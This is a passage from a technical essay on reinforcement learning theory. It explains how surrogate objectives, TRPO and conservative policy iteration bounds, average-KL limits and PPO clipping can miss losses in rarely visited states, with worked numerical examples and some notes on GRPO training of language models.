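Mixing many problems in each batch weakens this effect but does not remove it. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) splits a GRPO update's effect on one prompt into that prompt's own contribution and the combined contribution of all the others. GRPO subtracts the mean reward within each group of responses, but this doesn't make the other prompts' contributions cancel out.

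*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against direct conflict between responses as a general explanation for why models fail to learn certain problems. It compared the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, both within a problem and across the training batch, and found little interference between whole responses. Nguyen and colleagues instead tracked the probability of correct solutions outside the batch, so the two results can both be right.

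In these language-model experiments, the problems come from a fixed list, so a change in policy doesn't affect how often each one appears. The results show worse behaviour outside the batch, but not the increase in visits that makes such behaviour so harmful in the two-state example.

### Missing data and wrong estimates

Enough data from a rare state could counteract the effect of parameter sharing, but most batches in the one-parameter example contain no sample of the −10. When a state is missing from the batch, training changes the network's behaviour there only as a side effect of what it learns from other states.

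This by-product can be bad because a policy's habits shape what it learns. Suppose a driver always comes to a junction from the office and learns to turn left at the petrol station. The rule fails when the driver takes a new route and reaches the junction from the other side. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses the term *out-of-trajectory generalisation* for acting well on alternative routes through the same environment. It distinguishes ordinary spurious correlations from those that the agent's behaviour helps to create, such as the driver's.

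Advantage estimates at a rare state can also be wrong. Hessel and colleagues warn that an overestimated value for a rarely taken action can mislead an agent. Suppose a network is trained to estimate action values from a batch that contains no −10. The batch has no example of going right in state 2, so the network's estimate for that action is an extrapolation. Because going right looked better than going left in state 1, the network might extend that pattern to state 2 and estimate a value of 1.5. Separate probabilities would not help then, because the learner would set $p_2$ to 1 based on this estimate. Some methods reduce this risk by training two value networks and using the lower of their estimates.

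Such a mistake would barely affect the usual measures of accuracy. Kakade and Langford take the largest error over the actions in each state and average it over the old policy's visits. An estimate of 1.5 for an action that yields −10 is wrong by 11.5, but it adds only about 0.115 to this average because the old policy rarely visits state 2. They show that if the average error is below $\varepsilon/2$, choosing the actions with the highest estimates comes within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible policy advantage. But the policy advantage also weights states by the old policy's visits, so this guarantees a nearly maximal surrogate but not a good return. The classical guarantee for fully greedy methods depends instead on the largest error in any state, so the 11.5 would count in full.

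### Neglected improvements at unlikely states

The low weight on rare states also makes improvements there look unimportant. In the version with separate probabilities, avoiding the −10 in state 2 adds only 0.0011 to the surrogate gain, though it adds 0.11 per episode once the policy always goes there. An exact maximiser still makes the improvement, since any positive weight is enough. But a gradient method changes the policy in each state at a rate proportional to how often that state is visited, so it may barely make the improvement.

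Kakade and Langford show how this can get worse during training. Their task has two states, $i$ and $j$, and the policy has separate parameters for each. At first it spends 80% of its time in $i$ and 20% in $j$. Learning in $i$ makes the policy stay there more, so it visits $j$ less. This slows learning in $j$, which weakens the incentive to return. The share of time in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays at about 1 for a very long time (the plot's time axis has a scale of $10^7$).

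Kakade and Langford follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, so neither shared parameters nor noise causes this plateau. Small steps prevented the loss in the one-parameter example but don't prevent the plateau here. A learner that relied on samples would have the added problem of seeing state $j$, whose share is $10^{-7}$, only about once in ten million steps.

In their chain example, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, a policy that chooses at random never gets as far as learning something useful. From the leftmost state, the first step to the right takes three attempts on average. The next takes nine, because the policy usually falls back and has to repeat the first. Each further step takes twice as long as the one before, plus three. For a chain of $n$ states, the total is

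$$3 + 9 + 21 + \dots = 3\,(2^n - n - 1).$$

This is about 3,000 steps for 10 states and about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for 50.

Kakade and Langford point out that the learner's gradient estimate of zero is quite accurate in size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy. Data from another policy that reaches the goal wouldn't help much, because the weights needed to correct for the difference between the policies would be exponentially large.

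Kakade later presented a more general result in lecture slides. With $S$ states, a long enough horizon and a random starting policy, the gradient and the higher-order derivatives up to order about $S/\log S$ are all at most $2^{-S/2}$ in size, which is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for 50 states. A method that also uses the curvature of the return would therefore get almost no useful signal either.

A version of this happens when language models train on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains no correct answer about 98% of the time. All the rewards in the group are then equal, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds that the rarity of correct responses limits learning on truly hard questions, while allocating computation uniformly may waste it on questions the model already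 answers well.

Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on such problems can fall as well as stay flat. It fell mostly on problems whose correct solutions had a low probability from the start. Training on easier problems lowered that probability further, so correct solutions appeared even less often in later batches. Unlike state $j$, each problem is visited as often as before, but the chance of sampling a useful response to it shrinks much as the visits to $j$ do.

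To counter this, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's responses. This gave a higher many-attempts score than ordinary GRPO for all three models on all four benchmarks, but lower single-attempt accuracy in seven of the twelve cases.

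## How large a step the theory can guarantee

The break-even step in the one-parameter example depends on how bad the rare state is, which the old data barely show. A learner can still be sure of an improvement if the predicted gain exceeds the surrogate's largest possible error, so several authors have bounded that error for a policy change of a given size.

### How far the visits can drift

Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. At the junction, the two drivers from the earlier example share one random number between 0 and 1. The old driver takes the motorway if it is below 0.8, the new driver if it is below 0.9. They choose different roads only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9. This happens with probability 0.1, which is also the total variation distance between their policies there. Sharing a random number in this way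 is an example of a *coupling*. Schulman and colleagues use the standard result that any two distributions at distance $\alpha$ have a coupling in which the samples agree with probability $1-\alpha$.

The drivers therefore make the same choice at each of the first $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. As long as they do, they are in the same state, so the chance that their states differ at step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha$ at 1%, that is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Discounting these chances and adding them up limits how many visits can move from some states to others:

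$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big) = \frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted visits total 100. At most about 9 of them can move to other states if $\alpha$ is 0.1%, and at most about 50 if $\alpha$ is 1%.

### The TRPO guarantee

The coupling also limits $g(s)$. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so $g(s)$ is the average difference between the advantages of the new driver's action and the old driver's action. This difference is zero when the drivers choose the same action. Otherwise its absolute value is at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The drivers choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$, so $|g(s)| \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$.

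At worst, a visit moves from a state where $g$ is $2\alpha\varepsilon$ to one where it is $-2\alpha\varepsilon$, which costs $4\alpha\varepsilon$. Multiplying this by the number of visits that can move gives the main theorem of the TRPO paper:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{surrogate gain} - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $\alpha$ comes from the drift in visits and the other from $g$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the drivers can disagree at any step, and the other because one disagreement can affect every later step.

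The right-hand side is zero when the new policy equals the old one, so its maximum can't be negative. A learner that maximises it at every update, using exact advantages, therefore never gets worse. Schulman and colleagues replace $\alpha^2$ with the largest KL divergence in any state, and the bound still holds by Pinsker's inequality. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is then $39{,}600\,\varepsilon$ times that divergence.

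### Conservative policy iteration

The earlier guarantee of Kakade and Langford covers only mixtures of the old policy and a candidate, with $\alpha$ now the candidate's weight. Neural-network updates don't produce such mixtures, which is why Schulman and colleagues wanted a more general result. For mixtures, though, the older bound is sharper. Let $S$ be the surrogate gain of switching to the candidate completely, and $g_{\max}$ the largest absolute value of the candidate's $g(s)$ in any state. In unnormalised units,

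$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \alpha S - \frac{2\gamma\, g_{\max}\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

Replacing the second bracket in the denominator with $1-\gamma$ makes the bound slightly weaker but easy to maximise. The best step is

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2 S}{4\gamma\, g_{\max}},$$

and at that step the penalty is exactly half the predicted gain, so the other half is guaranteed.

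Since $g_{\max}$ is unknown, Kakade and Langford use the largest value the rewards allow. If every reward is between 0 and $R$, no advantage can exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the step becomes $(1-\gamma)^3 S/(4R)$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and the surrogate predicts a gain of 10 from a full switch. The step is then 0.0000025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0000125, so it would take 800,000 such gains to add up to 10.

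In each cycle, the full algorithm gets a candidate policy from another method and estimates its policy advantage from new runs. If the estimate is too small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it mixes a little of the candidate into the current policy. Kakade and Langford prove that, with high probability, every update improves the return and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\kappa^2$ candidates, where $\kappa$ is how far, in their normalised units, a candidate's policy advantage may fall short of the best possible. For $R = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the limit is 72 million candidates.

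Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state example makes their bound exact for every $\alpha$, but they don't give it. In one such example, an agent starts in state 1, where staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives 1 and moves the agent permanently to state 2. In state 2, one action gives 0 and the other gives −1. The old policy always stays in state 1 and would choose the action that gives 0 in state 2. The candidate policy leaves state 1 and then chooses the action that gives −1 at every step.

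The old policy never visits state 2, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the surrogate predicts that a full switch will gain 100. The true change is −98. For a mixture, the true gain is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which equals the bound at every $\alpha$. The mixture beats the old policy only if $\alpha$ is below about 1%. The penalty can't be made smaller for mixtures in general, then, without using more information about the problem.

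### How strict the guarantee is

Since $|g(s)|$ is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$, the surrogate gain is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The TRPO bound can be positive only if this exceeds the penalty, which requires

$$\alpha < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

The limit is about 5.6% at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.5% at 0.99 and 0.05% at 0.999. Even these limits hold only if the new policy improves by the largest possible amount at every state the old policy visits. The sharper formula for the drift in visits only doubles the limit at $\gamma = 0.99$, to about 1%. The largest gain the TRPO bound can guarantee from one update is $\varepsilon/(4\gamma)$, about a quarter of the largest absolute advantage of any action.

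Practical methods take much larger steps. Even if every probability ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the range used to illustrate PPO, the total variation distance could reach 0.1, about 20 times the limit at $\gamma = 0.99$. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty from their theory would make steps very small, so TRPO uses a fixed limit on the average KL divergence instead.

The bound is strict partly because it uses the maximum policy change over all states. If the policy changes by more than 0.5% in a single state, the bound guarantees nothing, even if neither policy ever visits that state.

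### Averaging the policy change over old visits

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) removed one of the two maxima by replacing $\alpha$ in the drift with $\bar\alpha$, the average total variation distance over the old policy's visits. This works because the two policies are still in the same state when they first choose different actions, so the old policy has reached that state too. If only one in 10,000 of the old policy's visits is to a certain state, a complete change of behaviour there adds just 0.0001 to $\bar\alpha$. That change can redirect few visits unless changes elsewhere lead the new policy to the state more often.

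The proof uses the matrix identity for the change in visits with the two policies exchanged:

$$d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}} = \gamma\, G_{\text{new}}\, \Delta\, d_{\text{old}}.$$

The identity now starts from the old policy's visits. The changed choices redirect some of them, and $G_{\text{new}}$ counts the later visits under the new policy. At most $\gamma\bar\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ visits can move in total, which gives

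$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{surrogate gain} - \frac{2\gamma\,\bar\alpha\, g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is now the largest $|g(s)|$ of the new policy itself.

A learner can estimate $\bar\alpha$ from its log and so bound how many visits move to other states. But the log can't bound how badly the new policy acts in those states, because $g_{\max}$ is a maximum over all states, including those missing from the log. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.001$, at most about 10 of the 100 visits can move. If they all move to a state where $g$ is −5, the new policy loses about 50, and the old data may give no sign of it.

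Achiam notes that setting this term to a worst-case value may make the steps too cautious, while a reasonable guess may let performance fall. He also extends the bound to estimated advantages. This adds a penalty equal to twice the largest estimation error in each state, multiplied by the policy change and averaged over the old policy's state visits. $g_{\max}$ still refers to the true advantages.

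In principle, the penalty can disappear. Achiam's bound holds with any function of the state in place of the old policy's values, and with the new policy's values it becomes an equality. This is the same remedy as replacing outdated action values and is impractical for the same reason.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used the result to justify limiting the average KL divergence. If the limit is $\delta$, the loss in one update is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The old policy satisfies the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain is at least zero and the loss can't exceed the penalty. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula allows a loss of 1,400 times $g_{\max}$. But the performance difference lemma already rules out a loss of more than 100 times $g_{\max}$, because there are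 only 100 discounted visits. The formula's bound shrinks as $\delta$ does, but at this $\gamma$ it improves on the lemma's only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005.

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that both sides are zero when the policies are identical. Kakade and Langford's claim is much stronger, since their example attains their bound for every step size.

*Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) removes the second maximum too, by assuming that every state has at least some minimum positive probability of starting an episode. The error is then at most a constant times the *square* of the policy change averaged over the old policy's visits. Every state counts toward this average because the old policy visits each one at least occasionally. But the constant must grow as the rarest state becomes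 rarer, or the bound would contradict the examples above. The assumption is therefore of little use unless the minimum probability is substantial.

### Safe policy iteration

Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, tightened the remaining term. Because the error depends only on how $g$ differs between states, they use the range of $g$, its largest value minus its smallest. Their penalty is

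$$\frac{\gamma\,\bar\alpha\,(\max g - \min g)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is never larger than Achiam's penalty, and it is half the size if the lowest value of $g$ is zero.

Like conservative policy iteration, their algorithm mixes a candidate into the old policy, but the step depends on how much the candidate actually differs from the old policy and how widely its $g$ varies. If the bound is largest at a step of 1 or more, the algorithm switches to the candidate completely. The guaranteed gain is never smaller than that of conservative policy iteration, and it can be much larger near the optimum because the greedy policy differs little from the current one there. Metelli and colleagues also describe a version with a separate step for each state, which leaves the policy unchanged wherever the candidate's $g$ is negative. This removes the harmful terms, but it requires knowing $g$ in each state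 and being able to change the policy in each state separately.

The one-parameter example shows how much these refinements can help. Its episodes last at most two steps and have no discounting, so only the second step can add error and the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ drop out. For a policy change of $\alpha = p - 0.01$, the predicted gain is $0.28\alpha$.

| Penalty | Value in the example | Gain guaranteed for steps below |
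|---|---|---|
| TRPO: $4\varepsilon\alpha^2$ | $43.6\alpha^2$ | 0.0064 |
| Achiam: $2\bar\alpha\, g_{\max}$ | $22\alpha^2$ | 0.0127 |
| Safe policy iteration: $\bar\alpha\,(\max g - \min g)$ | $11.4\alpha^2$ | 0.0246 |
| Exact error | $11\alpha^2$ | 0.0255 |

The last bound comes within 4% of the true break-even step. But all three penalties use the advantage of −10.89 in state 2, which the learner can't see in most batches. In a typical batch, the largest advantage it can see is about 0.5. Putting that into the TRPO formula gives a penalty of about $2\alpha^2$ and a predicted gain of $0.5\alpha$. The learner would then raise $p$ to about 0.136, expecting to gain at least 0.03, but would actually lose 0.14. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply when the learner estimates $\varepsilon$ from data that lack the worst action.

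Metelli and colleagues avoid this mistake when learning from samples. Estimating the range of $g$ accurately would need too much data, so they replace it with the largest value the rewards allow, and they go back to using the largest policy change in any state. This keeps the guarantee but gives up much of the improvement. They also leave the policy unchanged in states that never appear in the samples, which is possible because they store a separate policy for each state.

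Caution also slows learning. For rewards between 0 and 1, Metelli and colleagues show that after $N$ updates the policy is within

$$\frac{8\gamma}{N\,d_{\min}^2\,(1-\gamma)^3}$$

of the optimal return, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share of visits that any state receives under any policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a smallest share of one in a thousand, a guarantee of coming within 1 of the optimum takes about 8 trillion updates. Exact policy iteration needs only a few hundred, because its error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. Metelli and colleagues don't find this surprising, since with exact advantages a full step is safe anyway. They intend the cautious methods for cases where the advantages are only approximate.

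### When the values are approximate

The guarantees are hardest to keep when values have to be approximated. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that both conservative and safe policy iteration rely on accurate values for essentially every state and action. A neural network, or any other approximation with fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs, generally can't provide them.

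Their alternative, reliable policy iteration, chooses the estimate of the action values that rises furthest from the previous one, rather than the most accurate estimate, subject to two conditions. No entry may fall, and no entry may exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the same estimate gives to what follows under the current policy. The second condition keeps the estimate from exceeding the true action values. The true return can still fall from one update to the next, but it never falls below the estimate, which itself never decreases. A conservative version adds mixing and chooses the step that maximises a bound much like that of Metelli and colleagues, with extra terms for the approximation error. Its guaranteed gain is relative to the estimate, not to the old policy's true return.

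Eshwar and colleagues tested the methods on two small problems, using random features to approximate the values. In a stock-control problem with 50 states, conservative and safe policy iteration often estimated the returns very accurately, yet reliable policy iteration found better policies on average. On a 50-state chain with rewards in only two places, conservative policy iteration did poorly because it learned slowly. The new methods can stall when the approximation cannot represent an estimate that satisfies both conditions and is higher than the last. Eshwar and colleagues see this as a trade-off for avoiding harmful updates.

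The conditions still have to hold for every state and action. In the two small problems, the algorithm has access to the rewards and transitions, so it can check the conditions. For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues added the conditions to the training loss as a penalty. Their method matched or beat a standard one on all five tasks, and its estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, though some exceeded them early in training. A penalty computed from visited states can't enforce the conditions in states the robot has never reached.

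### What the bounds are good for

Few people who have worked with these bounds would use them to set a step size. Achiam and colleagues describe the penalties as "quite steep" when the discount factor is close to 1, and they use a trust region instead because the guaranteed update would take steps that are too small. For conservative policy iteration, Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, likewise advises searching for a good step by trial or fixing $\alpha$ at some small value. He finds that conservative policy iteration's guarantee on the final policy can be arbitrarily better than that of approximate policy iteration with full steps, but that it needs many more updates. Making the tolerated error ten times smaller multiplies the number of updates in Kakade and Langford's analysis by 100, whereas approximate policy iteration needs only a fixed number more.

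The bounds are still the usual argument for limiting policy changes at all. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, starts from the TRPO theorem and derives the goal of maximising the surrogate while limiting the largest total variation distance in any state. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) goes further and concludes that raising the surrogate guarantees a better return as long as the deviation is controlled. That is true only if the surrogate gain exceeds the penalty, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ limits the policy change to half a per cent in every state. For text, the length of the response takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee also allows only small policy changes when responses are long.

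The bounds are useful whatever their constants. They show that the error can be large only if the new policy shifts many visits to different states and $g$ differs greatly between the states that lose visits and those that gain them. Limiting either the shift or the difference is enough to limit the error. Kakade and Langford's example shows that the worst case can happen. But typical problems are much milder, so a step hundreds of times larger than the guaranteed one may work well, and the theory gives no way to identify the mild problems in advance. Knowing $g_{\max}$ would settle this, but a learner can't measure it with only the old policy's data.

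## Why safeguards measured on old states can miss the danger

Practical methods replace the theory's tiny steps with limits on the policy change that the learner can compute from the batch it already has. TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, and PPO clips their probability ratios. Both safeguards compare the policies only in states that the old policy visited, and mostly in those it visited often, which is the same weighting that makes the surrogate misleading.

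### TRPO's average limit

The theorem behind TRPO calls for a limit on the largest KL divergence in any state. Schulman and colleagues considered imposing exactly that, but it means one constraint for every state, which they judged impractical to solve. The maximum is also hard to estimate from samples. They replaced it with a single constraint,

$$\sum_s w_{\text{old}}(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta,$$

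where $w_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the share of the old policy's visits that go to state $s$. They describe the average as a "heuristic approximation".

Schulman and colleagues' direct evidence that replacing the maximum with the average does little harm comes from one easy task. The maximum version was tractable only on cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, with a linear policy of six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly than the average version, and they concluded that the two constraints have a similar effect. On the simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, they could run only the average version, with $\delta = 0.01$. It learned all of these tasks, so the average limit works much of the time.

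Some theory also supports limiting the average KL. Pinsker's inequality carries over to averages because the average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). If the average KL is $\delta$, the average total variation distance is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, as Achiam showed. For $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 7%. Achiam and colleagues consider the average limit principled for this reason, and add that trust-region steps usually improve the policy.

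But this limits only how many visits can shift to other states, not how badly the new policy acts there. In *FERPO*, Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) derive a method for training robots from an average-KL limit and acknowledge that it does not guarantee the worst-state bound.

Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average KL divergence between the old and new policies can bound the maximum. Suppose the old policy reaches one context with probability $q$, the KL divergence there is 1, and the two policies agree everywhere else. The expected KL over a response is then $q$, while the largest KL is 1. As $q$ shrinks, the average goes to zero and the maximum stays at 1.

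In this counterexample alone, the surrogate still weights the rare context correctly, because the policies agree everywhere else and the new policy reaches that context exactly as often as the old one did. To cause a serious loss, the new policy must also make the rare context common without exceeding the KL limit elsewhere. Over a long episode, a very small change at each step is enough to do this.

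### A corridor with a side exit

An agent walks down a corridor of 100 steps. At each step it can carry on or leave through a side exit. Reaching the end of the corridor gives a reward of 0. The exit leads to a side state, where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and an unsafe action gives −10. Either action ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

The new policy raises the probability of taking the exit at each step from the old policy's 0.0001 to 0.01, and lowers the probability of choosing the safe action from 99% to 1%. The chance of reaching the side state within 100 steps therefore rises from $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, about 1%, to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

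The KL divergence is about 0.0095 in each corridor state and 4.5 in the side state. Only one in 10,000 of the old policy's visits goes to the side state, so its 4.5 adds 0.00045 to the average. The average is about 0.0099, which is within TRPO's limit of 0.01. The limit places no practical constraint on the side state, since it would have allowed a KL divergence of 100 there if the policy had not changed in the corridor states.

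The side state is worth 0.89 under the old policy, so the surrogate predicts a gain from exiting more often.

| | Old visits | New visits | $g(s)$ | Share of surrogate gain | Share of true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor states | 99.5 | 63.4 | about 0.0088 | 0.872 | 0.555 |
| Side state | 0.010 | 0.634 | −10.78 | −0.107 | −6.834 |
| Total | | | | 0.765 | −6.279 |

A learner with separate probabilities for each state would not choose this policy. It would leave its behavior in the side state unchanged, since acting badly there lowers even the surrogate by 0.107. If the states share parameters, the learner might be unable to change its behavior in one without changing it in the other. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, which shifts the log-odds of exiting and shifts the log-odds of the unsafe action by twice as much. (The log-odds of an action are the logarithm of its probability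 divided by the probability of not taking it.) Between the two policies above, the log-odds of exiting rise by 4.6 and those of the unsafe action by 9.2, so one setting of this parameter produces both changes. The surrogate keeps rising as the parameter moves in this direction, until the policy reaches the KL limit. A learner that solved TRPO's constrained problem exactly, with perfect advantages, would end up almost exactly at the bad policy.

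A KL limit of 0.01 in every state would have prevented the loss. The agent could still exit with probability 0.01, but the probability of the unsafe action could rise only from 1% to about 3%, and the true gain would be about +0.41. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result beyond the example, because this limit allows much larger policy changes than the TRPO bound does.

The average limit lets the visits move so far for two reasons. First, it applies per state, so small changes add up to a KL divergence of about 1 over a whole episode, which is a large change in behaviour. Second, TRPO puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, which averages over that policy's actions, so making a very rare action 100 times as likely adds little to the divergence. With the new policy first, as in the limit that Sanokowski and colleagues start from, the average would be about 0.037, and a limit of 0.01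 would rule the step out. However, the side state would still contribute only 0.00045 of that average, so a looser limit would allow the same step.

In practice the learner estimates the average from a batch. With 2,048 steps per batch, a common size for simulated robots, about 81% of batches contain no visit to the side state, and their measured KL is 0.0095. If a batch contains one visit, the measured average rises to about 0.0117, which is over the limit. The learner would then have to take a shorter step, so this unrepresentative batch is safer than the exact average.

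Checking each sampled state separately makes better use of such a visit. Sanokowski and colleagues describe an earlier method, relative entropy pathwise policy optimization (REPPO), that estimates the KL divergence at each state in the batch. Where the estimate exceeds the limit, REPPO drops the usual objective for that state and pulls the policy back towards the old one. This check would catch the side state even in a very large batch, where averaging would hide it. It can't help in the 81% of small batches that don't include the state.

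### How PPO's clipping works

PPO has no explicit limit on the KL divergence. For every sampled action it computes two numbers and keeps the smaller one:

$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big).$$

Here $r$ is the probability ratio, $A$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. The objective is the average of these numbers over the batch.

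PPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio and by the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, then keeps the smaller product. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. At a ratio of 1.1, both products are 2.2, and raising the ratio raises the objective. At a ratio of 1.5, the products are 3 and 2.4. PPO keeps 2.4, as it would at any higher ratio, so the sample no longer provides a gradient that makes the action more likely. At a ratio of 0.5, the products are 1 and 1.6. PPO keeps 1, which still depends on the ratio, so the sample's gradient pushes the action's probability back up.

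For an advantage of −2, the directions reverse. The objective is flat below a ratio of 0.8, because the action's probability has already fallen enough. Above 1.2, the penalty keeps growing. At a ratio of 1.5, PPO uses −3 rather than the clipped value, −2.4. Schulman and colleagues chose the minimum so that clipping removes the effect of a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

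The clip acts on each sample separately, but the action probabilities must sum to 1, so samples of one action can change the probability of another. At the driver's junction, the old policy takes the motorway with probability 0.8 and the back road with probability 0.2, and their advantages are +2 and −8. As the new policy shifts towards the motorway, the back road's ratio reaches 0.8 when its probability falls to 0.16, and its samples then stop contributing to the gradient. The motorway's samples keep contributing until their own ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.96. By then the back road's probability is 0.04, which gives a ratio of 0.2, far below the clip's lower limit of 0.8.

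Beyond that point the objective is flat, so it has no gradient to bring the policy back. *EPIC* (2026) illustrates this with two actions, each of which the old policy in effect takes half the time. With a clip of 0.2, both terms of the objective are flat once the probability of one action has fallen to 0.4 and that of the other has risen to 0.6. If the first probability falls further, to 0.001, the objective stays the same, but the KL divergence grows from 0.02 to about 2.8. The divergence has no upper limit as that probability approaches zero. Momentum in the optimiser, or updates from samples of other states that share parameters, can carry the policy across this flat region.

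Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of the clip. After each update, the learner measures the average KL over the batch. It doubles the penalty's weight if the average is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves it if the average is below the target divided by 1.5. On the seven robot tasks where clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, this adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target. The penalty also uses an average over old states, so it has the same weakness in the corridor as TRPO's limit.

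### Clipping with and without the rare loss in the batch

The one-parameter example shows when clipping protects the learner. In it, the policy goes right with probability $p$ at each of two decisions, and going right twice gives a reward of −10. Starting from $p = 0.01$, the ratio for "right" reaches 1.2 at $p = 0.012$. The table gives the slope of the clipped objective in $p$ just below and above that point, split by the samples that contribute to it. The typical batch has 1,000 episodes and no −10 reward, as do about 90% of batches of that size.

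| Samples | Exact, below 0.012 | Exact, above 0.012 | Typical batch, below | Typical batch, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in state 1 | 0.386 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Left in state 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Left in state 2 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in state 2 | −0.109 | −0.109 | no samples | no samples |
| Total | 0.280 | −0.106 | 0.500 | 0.005 |

With exact expectations, the clip works well. The objective rises until $p = 0.012$ and then falls, so the learner stops there, and the true return rises slightly, from 0.5039 to 0.5044. The penalty on going right in state 2 turns the slope negative. PPO doesn't clip this penalty because the ratio has moved in the harmful direction.

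That one-sidedness is essential here. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version that drops every sample whose ratio leaves the band, whatever the sign of its advantage. In the exact case, that version would also drop the −0.109, making the slope above 0.012 about 0.003, so the learner would continue past 0.012.

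The same thing happens to ordinary PPO in a typical batch, because the batch lacks the samples that carry the penalty. Above 0.012, the only remaining slope is 0.005, from going left in state 1. Going left there yields 0.5, slightly less than the batch average of 0.505, so its estimated advantage is −0.005 and the objective rises as the action becomes less likely. The clip has no effect until the action's probability ratio falls to 0.8, so its probability can drop from 0.99 to 0.792.

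At that point $p$ is 0.208. The true return has dropped from 0.504 to 0.128, but the clipped objective has risen by about 0.002. The ratio for "right" is now 20.8 in both states, even though the clip is meant to discourage ratios above 1.2.

*BandPO* (2026) points out that a fixed band on the ratio allows an action's probability to change in proportion to its old probability. With a clip of 0.2, "right" may rise by 0.002 before the objective goes flat for its own samples, while "left" may fall by 0.198. *BandPO* mainly addresses the opposite problem, that the clip stops rare but useful actions from becoming more likely. In the example, the narrow band on the rare action gives no protection, because lowering the common action's probability raises the rare one's anyway. There is also no ratio to clip for going right in state 2, since the batch has no sample of it. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as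 a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes more generally that PPO's clip constrains only the sampled actions, so the others can drift out of the trust region.

The objective favours raising $p$ only as far as 0.208, and a real learner may not get there. The slope above 0.012 is a hundredth of the slope below it, so a few plain gradient steps would hardly move $p$ any further. Adam, the optimiser usually used with PPO, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which could partly make up for the weak slope. If $p$ did reach 0.208, the policy would go right twice in about 4% of episodes, so a next batch of 1,000 episodes would contain about 43 losses of 10, and the learner would lower $p$ again. Those losses would do little harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would have happened before the learner could correct the mistake.

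How far PPO moves before it collects new data depends largely on the number of steps it takes per batch. Döring and colleagues prove that the error in the surrogate's gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance between the new and old parameters. For exact gradients and $C$ batches with $K$ steps of size $\eta$ each, they bound the smallest squared gradient reached so far by

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\eta C K} + c\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1),$$

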